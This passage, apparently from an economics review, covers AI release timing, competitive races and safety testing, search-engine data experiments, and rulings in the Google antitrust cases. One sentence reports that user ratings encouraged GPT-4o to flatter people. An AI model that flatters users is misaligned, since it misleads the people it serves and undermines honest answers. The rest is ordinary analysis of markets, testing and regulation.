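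In this model, competition leads firms to release earlier and with more bugs, as the claim about AI developers predicts. But this is relative to a monopolist who waits too long, so releasing somewhat earlier may be good for customers. The case for early release is weaker if faults hurt people who never chose the product, or if a patch comes too late to undo the damage.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) has a similar ranking of how often AI models are released. Competing developers release more often than a cartel would, because each release takes customers from the rival. But they release less often than a planner would, because they don't capture all the benefits of a better model. The ranking doesn't cover how well developers test.

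In this model, the two developers release more often when each release costs less. If a release costs 0.4% to 0.8% of their combined annual revenue, a developer answers its rival's latest model after a month or two, so first place changes hands between 8 and 12 times a year. If it costs 4% to 6%, each waits five to six months, and the lead changes two or three times a year. The developers hurry even though neither can keep the lead, so developers can have reason to hurry even without lock-in.

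### When customers report the faults

August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, added a form of user feedback to the release decision. In their model, the firm looks for bugs until it releases the product, and after that its customers find them. A larger customer base finds bugs faster. But bugs slow adoption and reduce customers' goodwill toward the firm, and the firm has to pay someone to read and sort the reports.

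August and Niculescu show that when more customers report bugs, a firm may release earlier or later, depending on its costs. When bugs badly damage the firm's goodwill and reports are cheap to process, more reporting brings the release forward. When reports are expensive to process and customers find bugs slowly compared with the firm's own testers, more reporting can delay the release, because the firm prefers to find more of the bugs itself. In one example of such a delay, doubling the potential market meant that more reporting led to an earlier release instead, because a larger group of customers finds bugs faster. The effects in these examples are small, since going from no customers reporting to all of them moves the best release date by no more than about 3% of the product's life.

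The length of that life can matter more. August and Niculescu find that, under some conditions, a firm whose product will soon be obsolete should release it as soon as it is good enough for people to adopt, because more testing would leave too little time to sell it. Many AI developers replace their models every few months. That alone could lead them to release early, whether or not they learn anything from users.

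Bug reports also differ from the feedback in a data feedback loop. They help the firm repair its current product, whereas ratings and conversations may help it train the next one. August and Niculescu's model has no rival that falls behind for lack of bug reports.

*Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026) comes closer to the full claim. In its model, which uses robotics as the main example, firms deploy products in a first period partly to learn from them, then expand in a second period when the products work better. If firms deployed early mainly to learn more than their rivals, requiring everyone to share data should make them deploy less at the start. This happens in the model when demand is elastic (customers respond strongly to price) or the market is maturing. When limited capacity constrains the market, however, sharing data makes firms deploy more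 at the start. Learning from use affects early deployment in this model, but removing the private advantage can either increase or reduce it. The firms choose how much to deploy, but not how long to test.

### Races for a single prize

Models of AI safety usually assume a much larger prize than a better chatbot. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *q* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *q* and otherwise causes a disaster.

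A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level *q*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *qe*. But it also adds ε/*n* to the chance that it wins and causes a disaster. These effects balance when *q* = μ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

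Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know every team's skill. The table shows the results for teams with an enmity of one.

| Importance of skill (μ) | Teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
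| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk, because a team's own recklessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins, and each team expects to win less often when it has more rivals. Information also adds to the danger, because a team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking risks. If everyone's skill is public, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts safety when the runner-up is close. In the fourth column, however, where skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

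With five teams, a μ of 2 and no information, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. In the release rule, enmity belongs in *v* because it determines how much a team loses if a rival finishes first.

This race model fits chatbots only loosely, partly because its teams compete once and don't learn from users. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster affects all the firms equally. A faulty chatbot can instead hurt its maker and help its competitors, which gives the maker a stronger reason to be careful.

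Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the effect of wanting to win from the effect of sharing the danger. In the model, three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe would destroy what all of them hope to gain, but each counts only its own third of the loss. In the release rule, reducing *s*, the share of the harm a firm counts, from 1 to a third in the starting case cuts testing from 4.6 weeks to 2.4 and raises the harm remaining at release from 10 to 30, even without a prize for being first.

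In Gan's central scenario, AI systems progress from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would extend this period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1%. The contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk. This figure is an average over the two orders in which Gan removes the contest and the sharing of danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the contest accounts for 44%.

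The 75% comes from a published scenario, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories choose the speed he assumes, so these percentages don't measure real laboratories. If laboratories do race that fast while bearing such risks, the model implies that something must strongly reward speed. Within this model, that reward can't be user data, because serving customers adds nothing to a laboratory's final payoff. Gan also finds that one laboratory can't achieve much by slowing down alone, since its rivals slow only part of the way.

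Whether rivals should know about each other's progress may depend on how often they interact. Armstrong and colleagues warn that in a single race, knowing that a rival is close tempts a team to gamble. But firms that interact repeatedly can also use this information to check whether the other is holding back. Gan describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep choosing how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Public leaderboards provide only some information about rivals' progress because they rank released models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this gap in another two-firm race, where a firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a delay.

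### Newcomers with less to lose

A company that runs software for its customers, as chatbot developers do, bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run the software themselves, according to *Patching the Cloud*. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, assume that an incumbent risks more damage to its reputation than a newcomer. The public is more likely to discover the faults of a model with many users, and some rules impose stricter requirements on companies that train with more computing power.

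One model is used to calculate how much data a newcomer needs to match the incumbent's performance. Each company has a set of training examples and decides how many to label with the most helpful answer and how many with the safest one. It then fits a linear regression, a simple statistical model whose errors shrink with more data in much the same way as those of language models. Training on safe answers reduces performance to some extent, and the incumbent has to use more of them because it faces a stricter safety requirement. No amount of data makes up for this loss, so the newcomer can match the incumbent with a finite dataset even if the incumbent's is infinite.

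The newcomer's advantage appears only when the incumbent has a lot of data. While the incumbent's dataset is small, the newcomer needs data in proportion to it. Over a middle range, a tenfold increase in the incumbent's data raises the amount the newcomer needs only about 5.6 times. Beyond that, more data for the incumbent hardly changes what the newcomer needs. These figures use a learning rate that other researchers estimated for language models. The advantage also shrinks quickly as the two companies' safety requirements become more alike. Halving the performance gap that these requirements create multiplies the data the newcomer needs by almost eight, or by more if the gap is already small.

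This is an argument against lock-in through data, but it makes the worry about safety worse, because the newcomer can enter only when it faces less pressure to be safe. Under the release rule, a newcomer that bears half the harm tests for 3.2 weeks and leaves 20, while an incumbent that bears all of it tests for 4.6 weeks and leaves 10. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn of "a race to the bottom for safety" and say that regulators who put more pressure on dominant firms may face a trade-off between competition and safety.

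The model describes how companies divide training data, so it applies to testing time only by analogy. It also assumes that every user picks the better-performing AI model, and it doesn't cover what happens after the newcomer enters. A newcomer that succeeds would attract more scrutiny and lose some of the freedom that helped it.

### Whether a dominant firm would test more

If rivals make each other hurry, a market that has already tipped might be safer. Vipra and Korinek say that concentration may allow developers to take more of the safety risks into account. One developer's accident can bring distrust and regulation on the whole industry, and a firm that is the whole industry can't shift these consequences onto others, which raises *s* in the release rule. It also has no close rival to beat, which lowers *v*. If *s* rose from 0.5 to 1 and *v* fell from 10 to 5, testing would increase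 from 1.8 weeks to 4.6, and the remaining harm would drop from 40 to 10.

On this view, developers hurry most before any of them has a secure lead. A leader whose position is secure has less reason to rush for user data, so lock-in, if it happened, would eventually weaken the pressure to release early.

Vipra and Korinek also give reasons to doubt that a dominant firm would be careful. Customers who can't easily leave can't punish a bad product, so the firm has less reason to invest in quality. That would lower *s*, and so would a dominant firm's influence over its regulators. If *v* fell to 5 but *s* stayed at 0.5, the harm left would be 20, which is less than 40 but twice the figure in the optimistic version. And if businesses throughout the economy used the same model, a single fault could affect all of them, which raises *H*. The firm would test longer in response only to the extent that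 it expected to pay for the damage.

The argument from concentration therefore depends mostly on *s*. Strict liability rules could raise *s* for a dominant firm, but they could also raise it for competing firms.

### Faults that only users find

A developer might release early because its own tests can't find the remaining faults. OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. It releases a series of increasingly capable models, learns from how people use them, and argues that society adapts more easily to gradual change than to one large step.

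Experience with ordinary software supports at least the point about faults. August and Niculescu explain that testers often can't reproduce an error a customer has found, because it depends on the customer's other programs and settings. Windows XP's first service pack addressed 29% of the errors involving the system and the programs running on it, with help from customers' automatic error reports. *Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* suggests that a company would probably have to test for more than half of a system's useful life to find even a third of its errors. People use chatbots in even more varied ways than they use operating systems.

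To include this in the release rule, suppose that 60 of the 100 units of expected harm come from faults that no laboratory test can find. Testing can reduce only the other 40, so the firm should stop after 2.8 weeks instead of 4.6. The expected harm at release is then 70 units, with 10 from faults that the laboratory could have found and 60 from those it could not. The firm therefore has reason to test less in the laboratory, but a full release is still not safe.

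The effects of releasing early depend on how quickly the firm finds and fixes faults after release. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes a 2012 model by Jiang and colleagues in which a firm that keeps testing after release can sensibly release earlier, with more bugs, and still have fewer failures over the product's lifetime. A developer that moves its testers to the next model as soon as it releases the current one would not get that benefit.

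Users also miss some faults, or even like them. For example, their ratings encouraged GPT-4o to flatter people. Outside testers and deliberate experiments are better for finding such faults than waiting for complaints.

### When a bad launch drives users away

A developer that wants user data has to keep its users. August and Niculescu note that instability and slow performance held back adoption of Windows Vista, and that compatibility problems held back adoption of Windows XP's second service pack. Similarly, in the bandit simulations, a firm that served its first users badly while it experimented lost most of the market to a rival with a worse learning method.

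The release rule can include this loss. Suppose that, besides the harm itself, a release with no testing would permanently drive away users worth *R* to the firm, and that testing reduces this loss at the same rate as the harm. The best testing time becomes ln(*k*(*sH* + *R*)/*v*)/*k*. If user data raise *v* from 5 to 10 but also make *R* equal to 100, the firm tests for 4.6 weeks, the same as if the data had no value, because the greater loss from releasing too early offsets the greater gain from getting users sooner.

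Whether releasing early wins a firm more users than waiting depends on how forgiving users are. In August and Niculescu's main case, where bugs reduce adoption only moderately, a firm that releases early has more users at every later date than one that waits to improve its product. If bugs put people off strongly enough, nobody adopts the product until its quality reaches a minimum. The risk of a bad launch may therefore stop a developer from releasing something unusable, but not make it much more cautious once the product passes that minimum. This risk also doesn't discourage faults that users don't notice or that mainly hurt other people.

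August and Niculescu's model has no competitor for disappointed customers to join. With a strong data feedback loop, users who leave for a rival also help improve the rival's product, so a bad launch harms the firm more than it would in the model.

### When staged release works best

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends staged release because it gives the developer more time to spot problems and limits the harm they do. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can also update or withdraw it.

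Suppose that each week of delay costs a firm 10, that the firm bears all the harm its model causes, and that its own testing removes faults at a rate of 0.5. Releasing the model to a small group of early users recovers 4 of the 10 through data and revenue but causes harm of 1 a week, so a week of limited release costs the firm 7 (10 − 4 + 1). Suppose the group's reports also raise the rate of fault removal to 0.7.

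| Strategy | Weeks before full release | Total expected harm | Total cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Test only in the laboratory, stopping when it suits the firm best | 3.2 | 20 | 52 |
| Test only in the laboratory, but for longer | 4.6 | 10 | 56 |
| Release to a small group, then to everyone | 3.3 | 13 | 33 |

In this example, staged release costs the firm much less than any alternative, and it does less harm than the release date the firm would otherwise choose. In general, for a given *s* and *H*, the firm's lowest possible cost depends only on *v*/*k*. A limited release is better for the firm than laboratory testing if it reduces that ratio, either because the early users provide something valuable or because they help find faults faster. In the example, the ratio falls from 20 to 10. If the early users suffered harm of 5 a week and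 found nothing the laboratory would have missed, the ratio would rise to 22, and the firm would do better to keep the product in the laboratory.

Diminishing returns to data strengthen the case for releasing to a small group. If quality grows with the logarithm of the number of users, 100,000 users improve a product about 71% as much as 10 million do. A developer that mainly wants to learn can therefore get most of what it needs without a full release. Developers who rush to release to everyone are more likely to want customers or publicity, unless feedback is so strong that having slightly less data than a rival would leave them behind.

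The small group also has to reveal what the firm needs to know. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) studies companies that adopt AI, not those that develop it, but they face a similar choice. A staged approach makes more sense when a company can learn what it needs from a pilot, and going ahead makes more sense when it can learn this only from full use. August and Niculescu find that having more beta testers, who try a product before its general release, can also lead a firm to release earlier or later. If the product has few bugs and the firm can process reports cheaply, it tends to use the larger group for longer, but if processing is expensive, it releases earlier.

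Some harms don't shrink when a model has fewer users. A single criminal could misuse a dangerous capability, and a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. In these cases, who gets access first matters more than how many people get it. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, consider AI models that can find security flaws in software. A defender has to find a flaw, write and test a patch, and wait for people to install it, while an attacker needs only one working exploit and can sometimes work it out from the patch.

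Landolt and colleagues find that giving a new model to defenders first works better than giving it to attackers and defenders at the same time or withholding it from both, since either alternative leaves the attacker with the shorter route. They find this remains the developer's best choice even after accounting for what the developer loses by delaying. The size of the benefit is less certain because they used a panel of language models to estimate what each side could do. Mozilla had early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the model's public release.

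Giving only a few companies early access to a model can also distort competition among the companies that depend on it. Vipra and Korinek give the example of OpenAI, which let Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 early. This gave these companies a head start on their competitors.

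## Experiments and court orders on search engines' user data

Researchers have measured the data feedback loop most directly in web search. When someone clicks on a search result, the click suggests that the page was useful, and the search engine can rank it higher for the next person who enters the same query. Google has about 90% of the market. Its critics attribute this partly to its huge record of past searches, while Google attributes it to a better product. Experiments can help separate these explanations, because a search engine can run the same algorithm with more or less data.

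### Varying a small engine's data

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run in April 2020 with Cliqz, a small German search engine that closed a few days later. Cliqz kept its algorithm and its index of web pages fixed and changed only the record of how often people had clicked on each link after each query. For 5,000 queries, it produced results with the full record and with 11 smaller versions, down to a thousandth of the original size. Two research assistants and 563 online workers then rated the results for 493 of the queries on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated Google's and Bing's results for the same queries, without knowing which engine had produced them.

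The researchers sorted the queries by popularity. People entered each of the least popular three-quarters only about once during the sample week, but these queries made up 56% of all searches. The next group, with an average of 1.2 searches per query, made up another 18%, so rare queries accounted for 74% of the traffic. The gains in the table are differences between estimates in the paper's supplement, *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?*. The last two columns show how far each engine's average rating was below Google's when Cliqz used all its data.

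| Popularity of query | Share of searches | Gain from 10% to 100% of Cliqz's data | Gain from 50% to 100% | Cliqz's gap to Google | Bing's gap to Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 11% | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.19 | −0.08 |
| Popular | 6% | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Less popular | 10% | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Rare | 18% | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Rarest | 56% | 0.93 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

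For the most popular queries, Cliqz did as well with a tenth of its data as with all of it. For the rarest queries, ten times as much data raised the rating by almost one point, and the last doubling of the data added 0.31. Weighted by traffic, that last doubling added about 0.2 points, while Cliqz was about 0.75 points behind Google. Another doubling would close roughly a quarter of the gap if it helped as much as the last one. Klein and colleagues leave open whether data alone could have closed the gap.

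The method may exaggerate the benefit of more data for rare queries. To simulate having half the data, Cliqz halved each link's click count and rounded down, so links with one click lost it. An engine with half as many users would keep more of these single clicks. In an illustration in the supplement, a total of 15 clicks shrinks to 4 rather than 7 or 8. There is also a bias in the other direction, because Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller records, and retraining would probably have made the results worse. With 1% of the data, much of the drop in quality came from Cliqz returning nothing for half of the rated queries.

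Klein and colleagues conclude that making large engines share data is necessary for more competition, though probably not sufficient. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, that more data would have improved a small engine's results. It does not show that every small engine needs Google's data to compete. Jens Prüfer, one of Klein's co-authors, also co-wrote the model in which almost any early lead ends in monopoly.

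### Taking away the leader's suggestions

A follower can also build up its own data, as Lei, Chen and Sen (2024) observed in *Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*. They worked with a Chinese technology company whose app suggests complete queries as people type. The company mixed its own suggestions with others it bought from the country's leading search engine through an automatic connection. For 108 days in 2021, it removed the leader's suggestions for a random half of more than 2.3 million users. The ranking algorithm and the app's look stayed the same for everyone.

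On average, people without the leader's suggestions were 4.6% less likely, in relative terms, to click on a suggestion. The drop was 8% to 9% in the first three weeks but about 4% in the last few. It was smaller for queries for which the company had collected more searches of its own, which suggests that the company's own data were gradually replacing the leader's. Lei and colleagues checked several other explanations, such as users getting used to the change, and found no support for them.

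The damage to search as a whole was slight. According to the study, a 10% change in clicks on suggestions changes clicks on the top search result by 1.85%, so the average loss of suggestion clicks would reduce the company's top-result clicks by a little under 1%.

This looks like a loop in which the follower catches up, at least partly. But the company had around 100 million monthly users, and a newcomer with a few thousand would need much longer. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the leader's data from that of its skill in using them, because the company received finished suggestions rather than raw records. Lei and colleagues conclude that relying on a leader's suggestions helps a follower at first but slows the growth of its own data.

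### Whether better results win users

Better search results contribute to the feedback loop only if they attract users. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested whether they do in a field experiment with 2,354 US desktop computer users, 1,461 of whom are in the final analysis. Nearly all of them used Google. A browser extension recorded which search engine they used over the next two months.

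The researchers asked one group of Google users to choose a search engine and showed them how to change it. Only 1.2% moved to Bing. They offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% switched. After the two weeks, this group also had to choose a search engine, and a third of those who had switched stayed with Bing. In an exit survey, 66% of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected. Many Google users seem to have underrated Bing because they had never really tried it.

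A third group received $10 to make Bing their default for only two days. Two months later, those who switched still made 46% of their searches on Bing. Some had come to prefer it, but 42% of those who kept using it said they had forgotten to switch back or that switching back was too much effort.

For half of the people offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, the extension also reversed the order of Bing's results on every page without telling them. They clicked on the top result 15.3 percentage points less often and gave Bing lower ratings. But once they were free to choose, Bing's share of their searches was only 3.4 points lower than among people who had seen the normal order. With a standard error of 2.9 points, this difference isn't statistically significant, and the true effect could be zero or as much as nine points.

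Allcott and colleagues then used Bing's records to estimate how much its results improve with more data. They followed 43,991 queries that were new to Bing and measured the click-through rate, the share of searches in which someone clicks on the top result. This rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of earlier searches. They estimate that Google's data would raise Bing's average click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

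They warn that this estimate is "more speculative than the rest of our findings". Clicks can change for reasons unrelated to data, for example because people who look up a news story on the first day are keener to read about it than those who look it up later. To exclude such changes, the researchers counted only those they could attribute to a new top result. This works if extra data affect clicks only by changing which results Bing shows and in what order. The estimate also comes entirely from new queries, most of which never become popular, so applying it to an engine with Google's traffic requires considerable extrapolation.

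Microsoft and Google both have links to the researchers. Microsoft supplied Bing's records, and Allcott, Castillo and Musolff used to work at Microsoft Research. Gentzkow has consulted for Google on litigation and belonged to a research group that Microsoft funded. The researchers write in a summary for ProMarket that Microsoft had no right to review the paper.

### Why data would help Cliqz more than Bing

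The two studies seem to disagree about data mostly because they describe engines of different sizes. On the rarest queries, raters in Klein and colleagues' study scored Cliqz one point below Google and Bing only a quarter of a point below. Bing already has far more data than Cliqz, and a query that is rare on a small engine can be common on a large one. Queries entered about once a week made up 74% of the searches in Cliqz's sample, whereas queries with fewer than 100 searches a year, or about two a week, make up only about 39% of Bing's.

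Allcott and colleagues also find that data help with individual queries. They estimate that the click-through rate for a new query rises by 6.1 points between its first search and its 5,000th. But Bing has already made much of this gain on many of the queries people enter, so even access to all of Google's data would raise Bing's average click-through rate by only 1.3 points.

The effect shrinks further because users respond weakly to quality. In the feedback-strength formula, *a* (the steepness of the learning curve) is modest for Bing, and *b* (users' response to quality) looks very small. For Cliqz, *a* was much larger, but nobody measured *b*, because people in that experiment rated results and didn't choose an engine.

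The figures for Bing allow a rough, illustrative estimate of feedback strength, which is not a published result. If a 15.3-point fall in click-through rate lowers Bing's market share by 3.4 points, then the 1.3-point rise in click-through rate that Bing would get from Google's data would add about 0.3 points of share. The people who had tried Bing were making 38% of their searches there, so this would raise the ratio of Bing's share to Google's by about 1.2%. Google's lead in desktop search is about 8 to 1. Dividing the logarithm of 1.012 by the logarithm of 8 gives a feedback strength of about 0.006. Even with the largest response to quality that the experiment allows, the strength is below 0.02, and a lead grows by itself only when the strength is above 1.

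This number could be too low, because the experiment lasted only two months and left out reviews and word of mouth, which could make people more responsive to quality over several years. But the true value would have to be more than fifty times higher to change the conclusion. In a simulation by Allcott and colleagues, giving Bing all of Google's query and click data leaves Google's share of desktop searches unchanged at 88.9%. If all users paid attention and knew how good both engines were, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%.

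Microsoft added ChatGPT to Bing in February 2023, but search engines' worldwide market shares barely moved over the next year and a half. Klein and colleagues suggest this shows how much data matter compared with algorithms, but it could just as well mean that users seldom switch for better quality.

### What the American court decided

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, chiefly through contracts that made it the default on browsers and phones. Mehta gave data a larger role than Allcott and colleagues do. He found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. It gathered as much user data in 13 months as Bing did in more than 17 years. He found that these data improve every stage of search and that the contracts kept rivals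 from getting enough of them to compete effectively. He also found that generative AI had not yet removed the need for user data in search.

The ruling also contains evidence for the other side. Allcott and colleagues quote its finding, based on Google's internal experiments, that a significant fall in quality "would not result in a significant loss of revenues". Mehta saw Google's freedom to ignore such risks as a sign of monopoly power. The finding also suggests that *b* is small, so that better data would win a rival few users. The two conclusions are compatible, because a default contract can protect Google by keeping people from trying anything else. Google spent $26 billion a year on default placement, but this doesn't show what the data were worth to it, because each search also brings in advertising revenue.

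In his September 2025 remedies decision, Mehta banned exclusive contracts, including those for Google's Gemini chatbot, but let Google keep its Chrome browser and continue paying for default placement. He also ordered Google to give qualified competitors part of its search index and some of its data on how people interact with results, but not its advertising data. The order takes AI products into account because Mehta wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance in search to generative AI. An AI company can qualify for the data if it competes with Google in general search or plans to.

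Both sides have appealed. The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the part of the ruling that lets Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states have also asked the court to ban Google from paying for default placement on phones (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the monopoly finding thrown out, arguing in its October brief that it won by competing on the merits (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for priority so that the court could hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The two sides are still arguing in the trial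 court about what the remedies require, and Google says the enforcers' proposals go beyond Mehta's order (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share data on rankings, queries, clicks and views with other search engines on fair terms, after anonymising its users' personal data. Google began offering a dataset in March 2024, but almost nobody bought it. The main reason, according to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026), was that Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users around the world had entered exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. The data were also four and a half months old on average when buyers received them.

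The European Commission found that Google's method removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries. Google was still offering plenty of data on popular queries, but a small engine can already answer many of those well and would gain more from data on the less common queries that were removed.

In July 2026 the Commission adopted a binding decision on how Google must comply. The decision doesn't accuse Google of breaking the law or impose a fine. Google must start sharing data in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The price depends on Google's cost of sharing the data, not on the data's value to rivals. Each company can have access for up to five years.

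Under the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, chatbots that offer search can qualify for Google's search data, although Google had tried to exclude them. An applicant needs at least 50,000 monthly users of its search service in the EU, and must either have offered search there for two years or be a new company with more than €50 million in investment. It may use the data to improve how its chatbot finds web pages, for instance when the chatbot looks up recent information before answering, but not to train general-purpose AI models.

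The new privacy method should preserve more of the rare queries. Google must put each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language, but the query itself no longer has to be popular. Google still has to remove queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names and street addresses, so rivals will keep missing some of the searches they know least about.

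Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, objects in AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026) that the decision would expose Europeans' private searches to unfamiliar companies without adequate anonymisation. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* argues that Google has a strong incentive to delay sharing or make the data less useful, because the price covers only costs and a modest return, leaving it almost no profit. It also criticises the Commission for not properly explaining why chatbots count as comparable to search engines, though it appeared before the Commission published its full reasoning.

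### Sharing data or giving rivals access to users

Schrepel and Pentland would rather help smaller developers reach users than make large developers share data. The experiment with Google and Bing users gives this some support. In the simulation, sharing data does not change Google's market share. Making Bing the default for two weeks and then asking everyone to choose would cut Google's market share by about 15 percentage points, because people would have tried Bing before choosing. Access to users also lets a rival collect its own data, as the Chinese company did once it stopped using the leader's suggestions.

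Making Bing the default everywhere would cut Google's share by 39 points, but Allcott and colleagues estimate that it would also cost the average person $73 a year, because many who strongly prefer Google would never get around to switching back. Being the default would also do little for an engine like Cliqz, because new users would soon notice its poor results for rare queries. Such an engine might need user data first, whereas one of Bing's size would probably benefit much more from being tried by more people than from getting more data.

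### From search engines to language models

The results on users' habits could well apply to chatbots. Someone who has used only one chatbot may underrate the others, just as many Google users underrated Bing. A company that controls a phone or browser can also put its own chatbot in front of people.

The learning curve for search engines is harder to apply to language models. A search engine uses clicks partly as a record of what people wanted when they typed the same or similar words, so it struggles with rare queries. A language model learns general patterns from large amounts of text and can often answer a question nobody has asked before. A shortage of user data on rare questions should therefore hurt a new chatbot less than it hurt Cliqz.

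Search data are also easier for a rival to use than chatbot ratings. Cliqz's record included clicks people made on Google and Bing, because its software collected searches on any engine. Those clicks were useful to Cliqz because all the engines link to the same web. A chatbot rating applies to an answer from one particular model, and may be much less useful for training a different one. Forcing chatbot developers to share ratings might therefore achieve less than sharing clicks does in search. However, rivals can also learn from a model's answers themselves through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

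Search data may also lose their value quickly, which would weaken the advantage of an early start. Lei and colleagues cite a study by Chiou and Tucker that found no change in click-through rates after Yahoo and Microsoft cut how long they kept data on individual users to 90 days.

The findings about search engines apply most directly to chatbots that look things up on the web. Their developers need to know which pages are useful for which queries, and Google has more evidence on that than anyone else. A rival's chatbot could have an excellent language model and still give poor answers about a local business or last week's news because it retrieved the wrong pages. But this advantage would go to Google because of its two decades in search, rather than to whichever company released its chatbot first.

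## Experiments in training language models on user feedback

Experiments show that user feedback can improve language models, but most of the measured gains are small or narrow, and developers can often get similar gains in other ways. Feedback is harder to use for a language model than for a search engine, which can use a click almost directly, because a reaction to one answer is a poor guide to how the model should answer a different question.

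### How a reaction becomes training

Developers start by logging what users do. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* gives a simple example from Continue, an open-source coding assistant. The software records a success if a programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion, and a failure if the programmer does something else or does nothing for ten seconds. A good suggestion is therefore recorded as a failure if the programmer spends more than ten seconds reading it.

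Chat is harder to score because most people don't comment on the answers they get. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs. Of 10,000 follow-up messages classified by a language model, about 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers then filtered the collection, discarding messages with no clear signal and correcting some misleading ones, which left 186,000 answers rated on a four-point scale.

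The next step is usually to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. The developer can then score answers that no user has seen. Peng and colleagues had the model they were training write eight answers to each question, and used their reward model to pick the best and the worst. They then trained the model on each pair to make the better answer more likely. Some methods don't use a reward model, such as KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, and Cursor's method for Tab.

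A reward model can keep feedback useful for longer. Cursor's Tab method needs reactions to the current model, but Peng and colleagues improved Meta's Llama 3.1 using WildChat users' reactions to OpenAI's models. An early leader's feedback could likewise help train its own later models, or those of a rival that obtained the feedback.

The last step is a live test, in which the developer gives different versions to randomly chosen users and compares their reactions. This shows whether people respond as the reward model predicted.

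Feedback can also be useful without changing the main model. According to Cursor's engineers, GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, scored each new suggestion with a small statistical model that had 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot didn't show suggestions that scored below 15%. Jackson and colleagues think the score estimated the chance that the user would accept the suggestion.

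### Whose conversations developers may use

The main developers' terms let them train on individuals' data much more freely than on businesses' data. OpenAI may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026). By default, it doesn't train on data from its business and education products, or from programmers who connect their own software to its models.

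In 2025, Anthropic began asking individual users for permission to train its models on their chats and coding sessions, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. If users agree, the company keeps the data for five years instead of 30 days. The change does not apply to commercial customers. Users still had this choice in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

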